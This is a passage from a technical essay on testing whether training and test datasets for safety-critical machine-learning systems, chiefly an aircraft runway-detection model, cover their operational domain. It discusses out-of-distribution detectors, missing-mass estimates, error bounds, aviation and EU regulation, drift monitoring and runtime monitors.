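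A higher density doesn't mean that an image is typical, either. Suppose an image consisted of 3,072 independent numbers, each with a standard normal distribution. Almost every sample would lie about 55 units from the centre, yet the density would be highest at the centre, where all the numbers are zero. A perfect model of this distribution would assign the highest density to a uniform grey image, which it would almost never generate.

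In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) add that densities depend on how developers choose to measure the data. If brightness is uniformly distributed from 1 to 100, every value has the same density. On a logarithmic scale, a brightness of 100 has 100 times the density of a brightness of 1, although the images are the same. The ratio between two samples' densities at the same point stays the same, because a change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor. But developers need a second sample to estimate this ratio.

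Researchers have proposed many repairs. Kim and Yoon add random noise to each image before scoring it, and add more if the image looks less like the stored training examples. This raises the entropy of foreign images, and it corrected the ordering on ten pairs of datasets. The method worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the model only the noise. The image then affects the score only through its similarity to the stored examples, which a separate pretrained network measures. It is therefore hard to see what the density model contributes, and the method misses any differences that the pretrained network misses.

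*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained density models mostly detect foreign images better than fully trained ones. Nalisnick and colleagues had found that models gave foreign images higher likelihoods than familiar ones throughout training, and concluded that stopping early would not prevent this. The benefit of stopping early may therefore depend on the datasets or the scoring method. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes judging batches of inputs by the likelihoods from every part of the model instead of a single score. Judging a batch is closer to what a completeness check needs, but it can reveal a condition missing from the training data only if the batch contains that condition.

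### Detectors that answer another question

Many detectors use a network that already performs the task, and check whether its features or its confidence look unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is a mistake in principle, because neither check determines whether the input came from a different distribution. Feature-based methods measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and confidence-based methods measure whether the network is unsure which label to assign.

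In one experiment, a network was trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and its features were used to detect dogs. The AUROC, which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen dog a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen valid image, was 0.537. Guessing would give 0.5. The network had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, and many of their features overlapped.

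Confidence was an unreliable test of whether an image was valid. Networks gave low confidence to valid photographs containing several objects, because more than one label was right, and high confidence to some foreign images. When Li and colleagues set thresholds on the usual confidence scores so that 95% of valid images passed, more than 60% of foreign images also passed, averaged over 14 networks and several datasets.

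They then examined the usual remedies:

- Larger networks helped slowly. Even a very large one trained on internet-scale data had more than 5% error on a difficult benchmark that no method using its features could remove.
- Training a network to be uncertain about a set of foreign images improved detection on most of the benchmarks, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of valid images.
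- Adding an "unseen" class worked only for foreign inputs like those in training. A network that had seen cups and skyscrapers as its foreign examples could detect bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.
- Measuring disagreement among plausible models became less useful as valid data accumulated, because the models came to agree with one another, even about foreign inputs.

The last objection applies to the ensemble monitor in the 2021 runway system, because collecting more data from approaches to familiar runways could also make its four networks agree more strongly about unfamiliar ones.

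Li and colleagues are persuasive about what these methods measure, but the practical conclusion is less drastic than their title. A detector can measure the wrong thing and still catch many bad inputs, as the runway monitor did with crops that contained no runway. But it can't support a claim that it will catch whatever the dataset lacks. Li and colleagues also point out that many applications need a model that copes with unfamiliar inputs, and that flagging them is sometimes the wrong aim. For example, a runway model may need to work at a new airfield.

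This criticism mostly does not apply to the classifier that compares a dataset with a reference sample, because it learns from examples of both. It does test whether the dataset is complete, but only for conditions that the reference sample contains.

### Estimating what the samples have missed

Although developers can't identify the regions they have never seen, they can estimate the total probability of those regions. This is the missing mass, the probability that the next operational input falls in a region the sample never entered. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the standard estimate from their wartime work on the Enigma cipher. If K₁ regions appear exactly once among n independent inputs, it is

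missing mass ≈ K₁ / n

With 120 such regions in 10,000 inputs, the estimate is 1.2%.

To see why, suppose we remove one input at random and treat it as newly arrived. It falls in an unseen region only if no other input fell there, which means that the region appears exactly once in the full sample. The chance of picking such an input is K₁/n. This estimates the missing mass for a sample of n − 1 inputs, but the average missing mass for n inputs differs by at most 1/n.

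*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, where n is the number of inputs. For 10,000 inputs, that means a typical error of up to 0.8 percentage points, which is large beside an estimate of 1.2%, though most distributions produce smaller errors.

The relative error can be much worse when the missing mass is tiny. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can achieve a small relative error for every distribution. The Good–Turing estimate does well when there is a long tail of rare regions, but not when the regions' probabilities fall geometrically. For example, if each region is half as likely as the one before, then in nearly a fifth of samples of size 10,000, no region appears exactly once. The estimate is then zero, even though the true missing mass is always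 positive.

The result also applies only to the total missing mass. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that existing intervals for missing mass don't cover individual unseen events. A missing mass of 1.2% could consist of thousands of harmless backgrounds or include one deadly condition. Developers can at least bound the probability of any single unseen region. At most 1,000 non-overlapping regions can each have a probability of 0.1% or more, and 10,000 independent inputs would miss a given one with a probability of at most 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045%. The chance of missing at least one is therefore below 5%. But a condition much rarer than 0.1% can still matter to safety.

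### The choice of regions

The estimate depends heavily on how the developers divide the domain, and a very coarse or very fine division gives a valid but unhelpful figure. If they use only two regions, fog and no fog, 10,000 inputs will probably include many of each, and the estimated missing mass will be zero. If they treat every distinct set of pixel values as a region, every image will be unique and the estimate will be 100%.

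A useful division groups inputs on which the model should perform similarly. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies this approach to deployed machine-learning systems, treats the choice of operating states as a key step. Finer states capture more of what affects reliability but leave fewer examples in each. The paper also replaces the requirement of one example with a threshold, since a region with a single image is hardly covered. Let K₂ and K₃ be the numbers of regions seen exactly twice and three times. The probability that the next input falls in a region with fewer than three examples is then approximately

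(K₁ + 2K₂ + 3K₃) / n

If K₁ is 120, K₂ is 45 and K₃ is 30, this is 3%, compared with 1.2% for regions with no examples at all.

Counting individual video frames would make the estimate too low. An aircraft that enters a region usually stays there for several frames, so hardly any region would appear exactly once and the estimated missing mass would be close to zero. The developers should instead count how many separate approaches entered each region, and use the total number of approaches as n.

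They should also not apply the estimate to a dataset they have deliberately filled with rare conditions, because its proportions no longer match those in operation. They can instead count how many inputs in the reference sample fall in regions the dataset lacks. If 30 out of 10,000 do, those regions account for about 0.3% of operational inputs.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies the estimator to language models by treating facts in the training data as regions. This works for a defined class of facts. A general-purpose model, however, has no stated operational domain, so there is no agreed set of regions for calculating the missing mass across all its uses.

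### No surprises in n inputs

Suppose the developers fix their regions, check n new independent inputs, and find that every one falls in a region the dataset covers. If the true probability of a surprise is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

With 10,000 inputs and no surprises, the 95% upper bound on the missing share of operation is about 0.03%. The bound would be meaningless if the developers drew the regions after looking at the new inputs, because they could always have drawn the regions wide enough to avoid a surprise.

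The same formula applies to failures, and it shows why testing alone cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates. To show that a system fails on fewer than one approach in a million, the developers would need about three million independent approaches without a failure. At the Florida campaign's rate of approaches per flight, that would take about 225,000 flights. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million approaches. Wiesbrock's railway system, which is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million, would need 300 million independent encounters with no misses.

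Claims below these limits need extra assumptions, such as independence between two sensors. If each sensor fails once in 1,000 approaches and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million approaches. If fog causes most of the failures in both, the joint rate could be close to one in 1,000. Verifying independence directly would take almost as many approaches as measuring the joint failure rate.

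### Testing against a range of plausible distributions

When developers can list the conditions but don't know their frequencies, they can replace the single reference distribution with a set of plausible ones. For example, weather records from different airfields and years might show that the sun is low in 5% to 15% of landings. The developers then reject the dataset only if it fails the test against every distribution in the set.

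A dataset of 1,000 independent images that included 80 with a low sun would fail a chi-squared test against a reference of exactly 10%, but would pass against this range. If only five images had a low sun, the dataset would fail even against 5%, the most favourable value in the range, with a χ² of about 43. The developers can therefore detect a serious shortage without knowing the true frequency.

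They can treat the error rate the same way. Suppose the model fails on 30% of landings under a low sun, 20% in fog and 1% otherwise. Suppose also that fog accounts for 0.1% to 1% of landings and never coincides with a low sun.

| Assumed frequencies | Low sun | Fog | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Least favourable | 15% | 1% | 5.5% |

The overall error is a weighted sum, so its highest and lowest values occur at the limits of the ranges, and the developers needn't check the combinations in between. Nearly all the difference between those two values comes from the low sun. Knowing more precisely how often the sun is low would narrow the range of possible error far more than better fog records would, although fog may still need its own safety limit.

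If the developers knew nothing about the frequencies, the worst-case error would be 30%, the error in the worst region. They can also allow for unseen regions. If these make up 1.2% of the operational distribution (the missing mass) and the model fails on all of them, the least favourable error rises from 5.5% to about 6.7%. This figure is cautious, but it depends on the missing mass estimate and on how the domain is divided into regions.

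Developers need outside evidence for the ranges and should set them before testing. If they keep widening the ranges, they will eventually include the proportions of their own dataset, and the dataset will always pass the test. A range of frequencies also cannot help with a parameter that nobody listed, because every distribution in the set will omit it.

### A domain that changes

All these estimates describe the distribution at the time of sampling. According to the Fraunhofer paper, assumptions about the inputs may stop holding because the environment changes, people give the system different tasks, or experience reveals conditions that the designers had overlooked. In the last case, the domain may not have changed, but the designers' description of it was wrong.

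Developers can look for change before the system enters service by dividing the reference sample by date. If a discriminator can separate approaches flown in one year from those flown in the next, at the same airfields and in the same months, either the domain or the recording equipment is probably changing. Developers will also need inputs from service to repeat the tests later, because passing them on last year's data puts no statistical limit on future changes, such as new construction at an airport.

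### Explanation methods as a later check

Once the developers have trained a model, they can examine what it relies on. Cima and colleagues recommend doing this with explanation methods, in addition to testing the data. Some of these methods show which parts of an image affect the output, as the blurring experiment did for the runway system. Others generate images that produce an especially strong response from the model, which may reveal that it recognises helicopters by a manufacturer's logo.

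The detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter shows what such a check can add. Comparing its training data with a reference sample of aircraft in flight might have revealed no problem, since both could include the R66, the helicopter with the cone-shaped rotor mounting, and still lack traffic cones. The mistake suggests that the training data lacked both cone-shaped objects that are not aircraft and helicopters with differently shaped mountings.

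This doesn't overcome the basic limit on comparing samples, because the new information comes from a person who knows that a traffic cone is not a helicopter. It also helped that the network had received an image of a cone. Methods that generate images can find some of these errors without waiting for the right object to appear, but they explore only the responses that someone chooses to examine.

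Cima and colleagues warn that people tend to see what they expect in the results, and that using these methods blindly can create false confidence. Developers can reduce that risk by writing down beforehand what the model should rely on, and by testing any suspected shortcut directly. For the helicopter detector, they could hide the rotor mounting in images of R66s and measure how often the network still detects the aircraft.

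## Accepting the dataset, extending it or narrowing the domain

A test can show that a dataset differs from its reference, but developers still have to decide whether the difference matters. They can use the difference to calculate an upper bound on the error rate in service, then compare that bound with the safety requirement. If the bound is too high, they can collect more data, reweight the existing data, add synthetic images or narrow the operational design domain.

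### From a distribution gap to an error rate

Let p(x) be the density of image x in operation, q(x) its density in the dataset, and ℓ(x) the model's error on it, from 0 to 1. The error in operation is

E_out = Σ p(x) ℓ(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · ℓ(x)

The fraction in brackets is the density ratio, which developers can estimate with a classifier. If it never exceeds B, then

E_out ≤ B · E_data

where E_data is the model's error on held-out images with the dataset's distribution.

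In the dataset where 0.5% of images show a low sun, compared with 10% in operation, B is 20. A model that fails on 30% of low-sun images and 1% of the others has an error of 1.145% on this dataset, so the bound is 20 × 1.145% = 22.9%, although the true error in operation is 3.9%. The bound is loose because it multiplies every error by 20, as if all errors were on low-sun images, but those images make up only 0.5% of the dataset, less than the 1.145% error. With the same dataset error, the highest possible error in operation is 10.6%, which occurs if the model fails on every low-sun image and makes its remaining errors on the others.

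The accuracy of a classifier that separates the dataset from the reference gives another bound. If the best possible classifier has accuracy a on equal-sized sets, the error can rise by at most 2a − 1. In this example a is 54.75%, so the error can rise by up to 9.5 percentage points, to about 10.6%. A real classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so using its measured accuracy can underestimate the gap.

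If the dataset lacks a region altogether, the density ratio there is infinite and the first bound is useless. Developers can then use the missing mass m. If the model's error is e on the rest of the domain, in operational proportions, then

E_out ≤ (1 − m)e + m

If the measured error is 1% and the missing mass is 2%, the error in operation could be as high as 2.98%. About two-thirds of that would come from inputs the model was never tested on.

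Developers can also rearrange the formula to find how much missing mass they can tolerate. If the safety requirement allows an error of at most T, the dataset is acceptable if

m ≤ (T − e) / (1 − e)

With T at 1.5% and e at 1%, m can be at most about 0.5%. If the requirement is one failure in a million, m must be below one in a million even if the model never fails elsewhere. Sampling alone can't practically show that m is this small, so the developers would need another argument about the missing conditions.

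Both e and m are estimates, so the developers should use their upper confidence limits. Suppose they check 10,000 new independent inputs and find 100 errors and no inputs outside the regions the dataset covers. The 97.5% upper limits are about 1.2% for the error and 0.04% for the missing mass. With at least 95% confidence, the error in operation is therefore below about 1.3%.

These bounds assume that the same image has the same correct answer in the dataset and in operation. If the labellers marked the edge of the paved surface but the aircraft's software needs the painted line, comparing images will not reveal the mismatch. The bounds also assume that the loss on each image is at most 1. An error in the position of a runway can be hundreds of pixels, so the developers should instead count failures, defined as errors above some tolerance.

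### Predicting accuracy without labels

The missing-mass bound assumes that the model fails on everything new, which may be far too pessimistic. If the developers have unlabelled images from operation, they can try to estimate how well the model performs on them. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, propose a method for classifiers:

1. Run the model on labelled images that it was not trained on, and record 12 signals for each, such as its highest class probability.
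2. Train a simple statistical model to predict from these signals whether the classifier's answer is correct.
3. Use those predictions to estimate the classifier's accuracy on a labelled test set and on the unlabelled images.
4. Test whether the second estimate is lower than the first by more than a chosen margin.

The last step works like one half of an equivalence test. The filter returns "suitable" only if there is enough evidence that accuracy has not fallen too far, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

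Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite photographs of different types of land use, with the margin set to zero. The filter never returned "suitable" in the about 8,400 experiments where accuracy was more than 3 percentage points lower than on the test set. Where accuracy was more than 3 points higher, it returned "suitable" over 80% of the time. These are good results, but the experiments reused the same 46 groups of images and three trained models, so they amount to far fewer than 29,000 independent trials.

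The method requires the accuracy estimates to be equally good on both sets of images. Suppose the estimate is 95% on the test set, where the true accuracy is 94%, and 93% on the operational images, where the true accuracy is 88%. Accuracy has fallen by 6 points, but the estimates show a fall of only 2, so a filter with a 3-point margin and enough data would wrongly approve the model.

Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a small operational sample to measure the estimation errors and correct the margin:

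m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_op

Here m is the margin, not the missing mass, and each Δ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy. The corrected margin in the example is 3 + 1 − 5 = −1, so the estimate for the operational images would have to be at least 1 point higher than the estimate for the test set. It is 2 points lower, so the filter would correctly withhold approval. The published experiments did not use this correction. Without knowing the estimation errors, nobody can guarantee the filter's rate of wrong approvals.

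The 2021 runway model was badly overconfident on runways excluded from training, so a filter based on similar signals would probably have overestimated its performance there. Pouget and colleagues also limit the method to average accuracy and say it does not address safety-critical uses that need good worst-case performance.

For runway images, labelling is usually the better choice. At 20 seconds per image, 2,000 labels take about 11 hours, which is little work compared with arranging the flights. The filter is more useful where labels are expensive or arrive months later. It could also help developers decide which recordings to label first.

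### Choosing a response to a failed test

The best response depends on whether the dataset lacks a condition or has it in the wrong proportion, and on how hard the condition is to film.

| Response | Best use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Collect targeted data | A condition with few or no images | Some conditions are rare or dangerous to fly in |
| Reweight existing data | Wrong proportions, with plenty of varied images of each condition | It can't fill an empty region |
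| Add synthetic data | Conditions that are rare or dangerous to film | The images may be easier for the model than real ones |
| Narrow the ODD | A condition the aircraft can reliably detect | The system is unavailable in that condition |

Targeted collection is the most direct response because it provides new real-world evidence. The coverage method that Stefani and colleagues applied to collision avoidance produces a list of missing combinations, which developers can turn into a flight plan, though not necessarily in the listed order. A condition can add no more to the overall error rate than its probability in service, so low sun could add up to 10 percentage points and fog only 0.1. Developers should collect low-sun data first unless fog has its own safety limit.

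Even a few flights can be informative. If the model fails on 30% of low-sun approaches, ten independent approaches have a 97% chance of including at least one failure. Showing that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 approaches without a failure, or about five flights at the rate of the Florida campaign. The approaches should be at different airfields and on different days, or they will provide much less evidence.

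Reweighting costs almost nothing, but it makes the dataset less informative. If image i has weight wᵢ, a common measure of its effective size is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the dataset with 1,000 low-sun images out of 200,000, each low-sun image needs a weight of 20 and each of the others about 0.9. The effective size is about 71,000, which is still large if the images are independent. If the dataset has one foggy image where it should have 200, that image needs a weight of 200, and the estimated failure rate in fog can only be 0% or 100%. Reweighting is also less reliable for training than for testing, because the weights may barely change what a large network learns if it can fit every training image.

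Synthetic images can show situations that are too dangerous to fly. EASA accepts them, and altered copies of real images, to fill gaps in completeness or representativeness. For test data, it prefers real images, with synthetic ones added where appropriate, for example at the limits of what the aircraft can do.

The developers need to check that these images belong to the operational domain. Mirroring a photograph of a runway reverses its painted numbers, and rotating it too far shows an angle at which no aircraft should be landing. Range checks can catch the excessive rotation but not the reversed numbers. A discriminator can compare synthetic images with real ones taken in the same conditions, but it will probably tell them apart by some harmless trace of the rendering software.

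Developers can run a more useful check by rendering the same views as a set of real photographs and comparing the model's errors on each pair. The 2021 runway model was more accurate on synthetic images than on real ones. The two sets showed different views, so this doesn't prove that the rendering made the task easier, but it is a good reason to distrust a low error in synthetic fog. Paired views in clear weather can't show whether the simulated fog is realistic, so the developers still need some real foggy approaches, which they should save for testing.

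Narrowing the ODD is the quickest response. EASA allows the learned component's ODD to be narrower than the operational domain of the whole system, for example by having stricter weather limits. In the low-sun example, excluding low sun would reduce the model's error from 3.9% to 1% but make the system unavailable for a tenth of landings. Excluding fog would affect only one landing in a thousand.

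An exclusion is useful only if the aircraft can enforce it. Software can calculate the sun's height from the time and the aircraft's position, and airports report visibility, though less precisely. No simple rule can exclude "unfamiliar backgrounds", but the developers could restrict the system to a list of tested runways. EASA treats moving an approved function to another airport as a "change of installation". The developers must collect and verify data for the new airport and test the model again, but they can reuse their data quality requirements.

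If the developers narrow the ODD to exclude low-sun landings, pilots will still make those landings, but without the system's guidance, so the safety analysis must cover the point at which the guidance stops. The developers should also recalculate the reference proportions, because each remaining condition becomes about 11% more common within the narrower ODD.

Developers can legitimately shrink the ODD to match the data they have if the aircraft can enforce every new limit and the rest of the system is safe outside the smaller ODD. For the runway system, it seems sensible to exclude fog until the dataset has enough foggy approaches, but to collect more data for low sun, because excluding low sun would switch the system off for a tenth of landings and make it much less useful.

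### What the authorities ask for

As of December 2026, aviation developers have detailed guidance from EASA but no finished set of rules. In Objective DA-04 of its concept paper (second issue, March 2024), EASA asks developers to write data quality requirements for all training, testing and verification data. These must cover completeness and representativeness, as well as matters such as the data's origin and labelling and the independence of the datasets.

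Under Objective DM-08, developers should confirm that the ODD and the datasets are appropriate. EASA expects this to include confirming that the test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". It does not define the necessary level. Each project chooses among the methods EASA suggests and sets the required significance.

EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards such domain-specific requirements.

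EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including operations with no human present.

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are jointly developing the industry's own standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. It will set out a process for certifying and approving AI in safety-related aviation products. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues expected it to be first published that year.

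The main document on AI safety for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It describes a lifecycle for datasets and includes completeness and representativeness among the properties developers should consider. It is a technical specification, not a law, and developers derive their data requirements from their own safety analysis.

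Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and decide how to address them. The Act does not specify a statistical test or a sufficient number of examples.

The EU has postponed these duties. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the Council gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Article 10 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Raposo argues in *A Frozen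 Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments mostly delayed the Act's duties and did little to fix its problems.

Article 10 affects aircraft and cars only indirectly, because the Act leaves their detailed requirements to the laws that already govern them. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to the section of the Act that contains Article 10.

The lack of a universal threshold is reasonable, because a missing mass of 2% might be tolerable in a tool whose every output a person checks, but not in one that guides an aircraft to the ground. However, developers may choose a threshold their dataset already meets. They can avoid this by deriving the threshold from the safety requirement, as in the formula for m, and agreeing on it with the authority before collecting the data. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recommends early, non-binding technical discussions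 to avoid surprises late in certification.

### Repeating the tests in service

The inputs the system receives in service are the first direct sample of the operational distribution. Developers can get a good approximation earlier by running the system on ordinary flights and recording what the camera sees, without showing any guidance to the pilots.

Under EASA's objective EXP-05, a system should be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution. Software can check the range of each image as it arrives, but a change in distribution appears only over many flights. For example, one landing under a low sun is normal, but 30 in a row may mean the airline has changed its timetable.

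EASA also wants developers to record data from everyday operation and look for changes such as inputs drifting away from the original ODD assumptions. An ordinary recorder is enough for this, since only accident investigation needs one that can survive a crash.

The simplest drift test compares each month's flights with the reference sample. At the 5% level, twelve independent monthly tests have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so the developers need a stricter level for each test. They should also compare each month with the same month in the reference sample, because a December sample will differ from an annual reference even if nothing has changed since the previous year.

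A cumulative sum test can find a small, lasting change without waiting for the end of the month. Suppose the developers want to know if the share of low-sun landings has risen from 10% to 15%. After each landing, they update a score:

S_new = max(0, S_old + ln(p₁/p₀))

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of what they observed under the new and old shares. A low-sun landing adds ln(0.15/0.10), or 0.41, and any other landing subtracts about 0.06. The score stays near zero while the old share is right and tends to climb if the new one is.

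If the alarm sounds when the score reaches 5, the test takes roughly 350 landings on average to detect the change and gives a false alarm about once in 15,000 landings. These figures assume independent landings. If one airline makes ten landings in an evening, low-sun landings will cluster and cause more false alarms.

The response depends on what has changed. If low sun has risen to 15% but the images look the same as before, the developers can update the weights without collecting new data. The model's expected error then rises from 3.9% to about 5.4%, and they can decide whether that is acceptable. If the recordings show a condition that the dataset lacks, such as a new kind of runway light, they need new data or a narrower ODD.

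The recordings can be biased too. If pilots switch the system off in bad weather, or the software saves only the images that its monitor accepts, the recordings will lack the conditions the developers need to find. The developers should record a random sample of approaches, including those on which pilots don't use the guidance, and separately save every input that the monitor flags. They can use the random sample to estimate how common each condition is, and the flagged inputs to look for gaps. Combining the two without weighting them would make unusual conditions look far too common.

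The developers can use some of the new recordings to extend the dataset, but they should keep others for the next round of tests. EASA's current guidance does not allow a model to continue learning in service, so the new data can improve only a later version, which the developers must verify before installing it. The aircraft will keep flying with the old model until then, so if the gap is serious, the model's use may need to be restricted immediately.

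### Can a monitor make up for an incomplete dataset?

Some engineers instead propose accepting that the network may fail and having a simpler system watch it. Cima and colleagues discuss ASTM F3269-17, a standard that takes this approach for unmanned aircraft. A monitor watches a complex function, such as the network, and if it detects danger, a switch hands control to a simpler recovery system. If engineers can certify the monitor, the switch and the recovery system, the complex function may not need the same level of assurance.

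This approach is attractive because checking a few simple limits is much easier than proving that a dataset covers its operational domain. In the automated taxiing system that Cima and colleagues describe, the monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite navigation shows it too far from the centreline. This works even if the network has failed on an image unlike anything in its training data, because the monitor can detect the drift without identifying its cause.

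Cima and colleagues object that stopping is not always safe, for example on an active runway, and is impossible on approach. Recognising danger may also be as hard as the original task. To detect another aircraft on the runway, a monitor would need to analyse the scene about as well as the system it monitors. If the monitor has to be that complex, they argue, engineers can probably build a more reliable system by putting the extra effort into the main function.

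They add that the switch can create new, unexpected interactions. Even a perfect monitor would only detect the network's failures, and the network could still fail too often to be useful. EASA does not recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance.

These objections are much weaker against a monitor that enforces a simple limit than against one that must recognise any unfamiliar scene. A check on the sun's height, for example, can enforce a narrower ODD without any understanding of the image. Cima and colleagues consider out-of-distribution detection essential, but they want it to have a high level of assurance together with the network, rather than be used as a reason to demand less of the network.

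The missing-mass bound shows how much a monitor could help. If it catches a share c of the inputs from the missing regions, and the aircraft handles those safely in some other way, then

E_out ≤ (1 − m)e + m(1 − c)

With e at 1%, m at 2% and c at 90%, the limit falls from 2.98% to 1.18%. But the developers can measure c only on the kinds of unfamiliar input they thought to test. For a condition nobody anticipated, c could be zero, and the limit would still be 2.98%.
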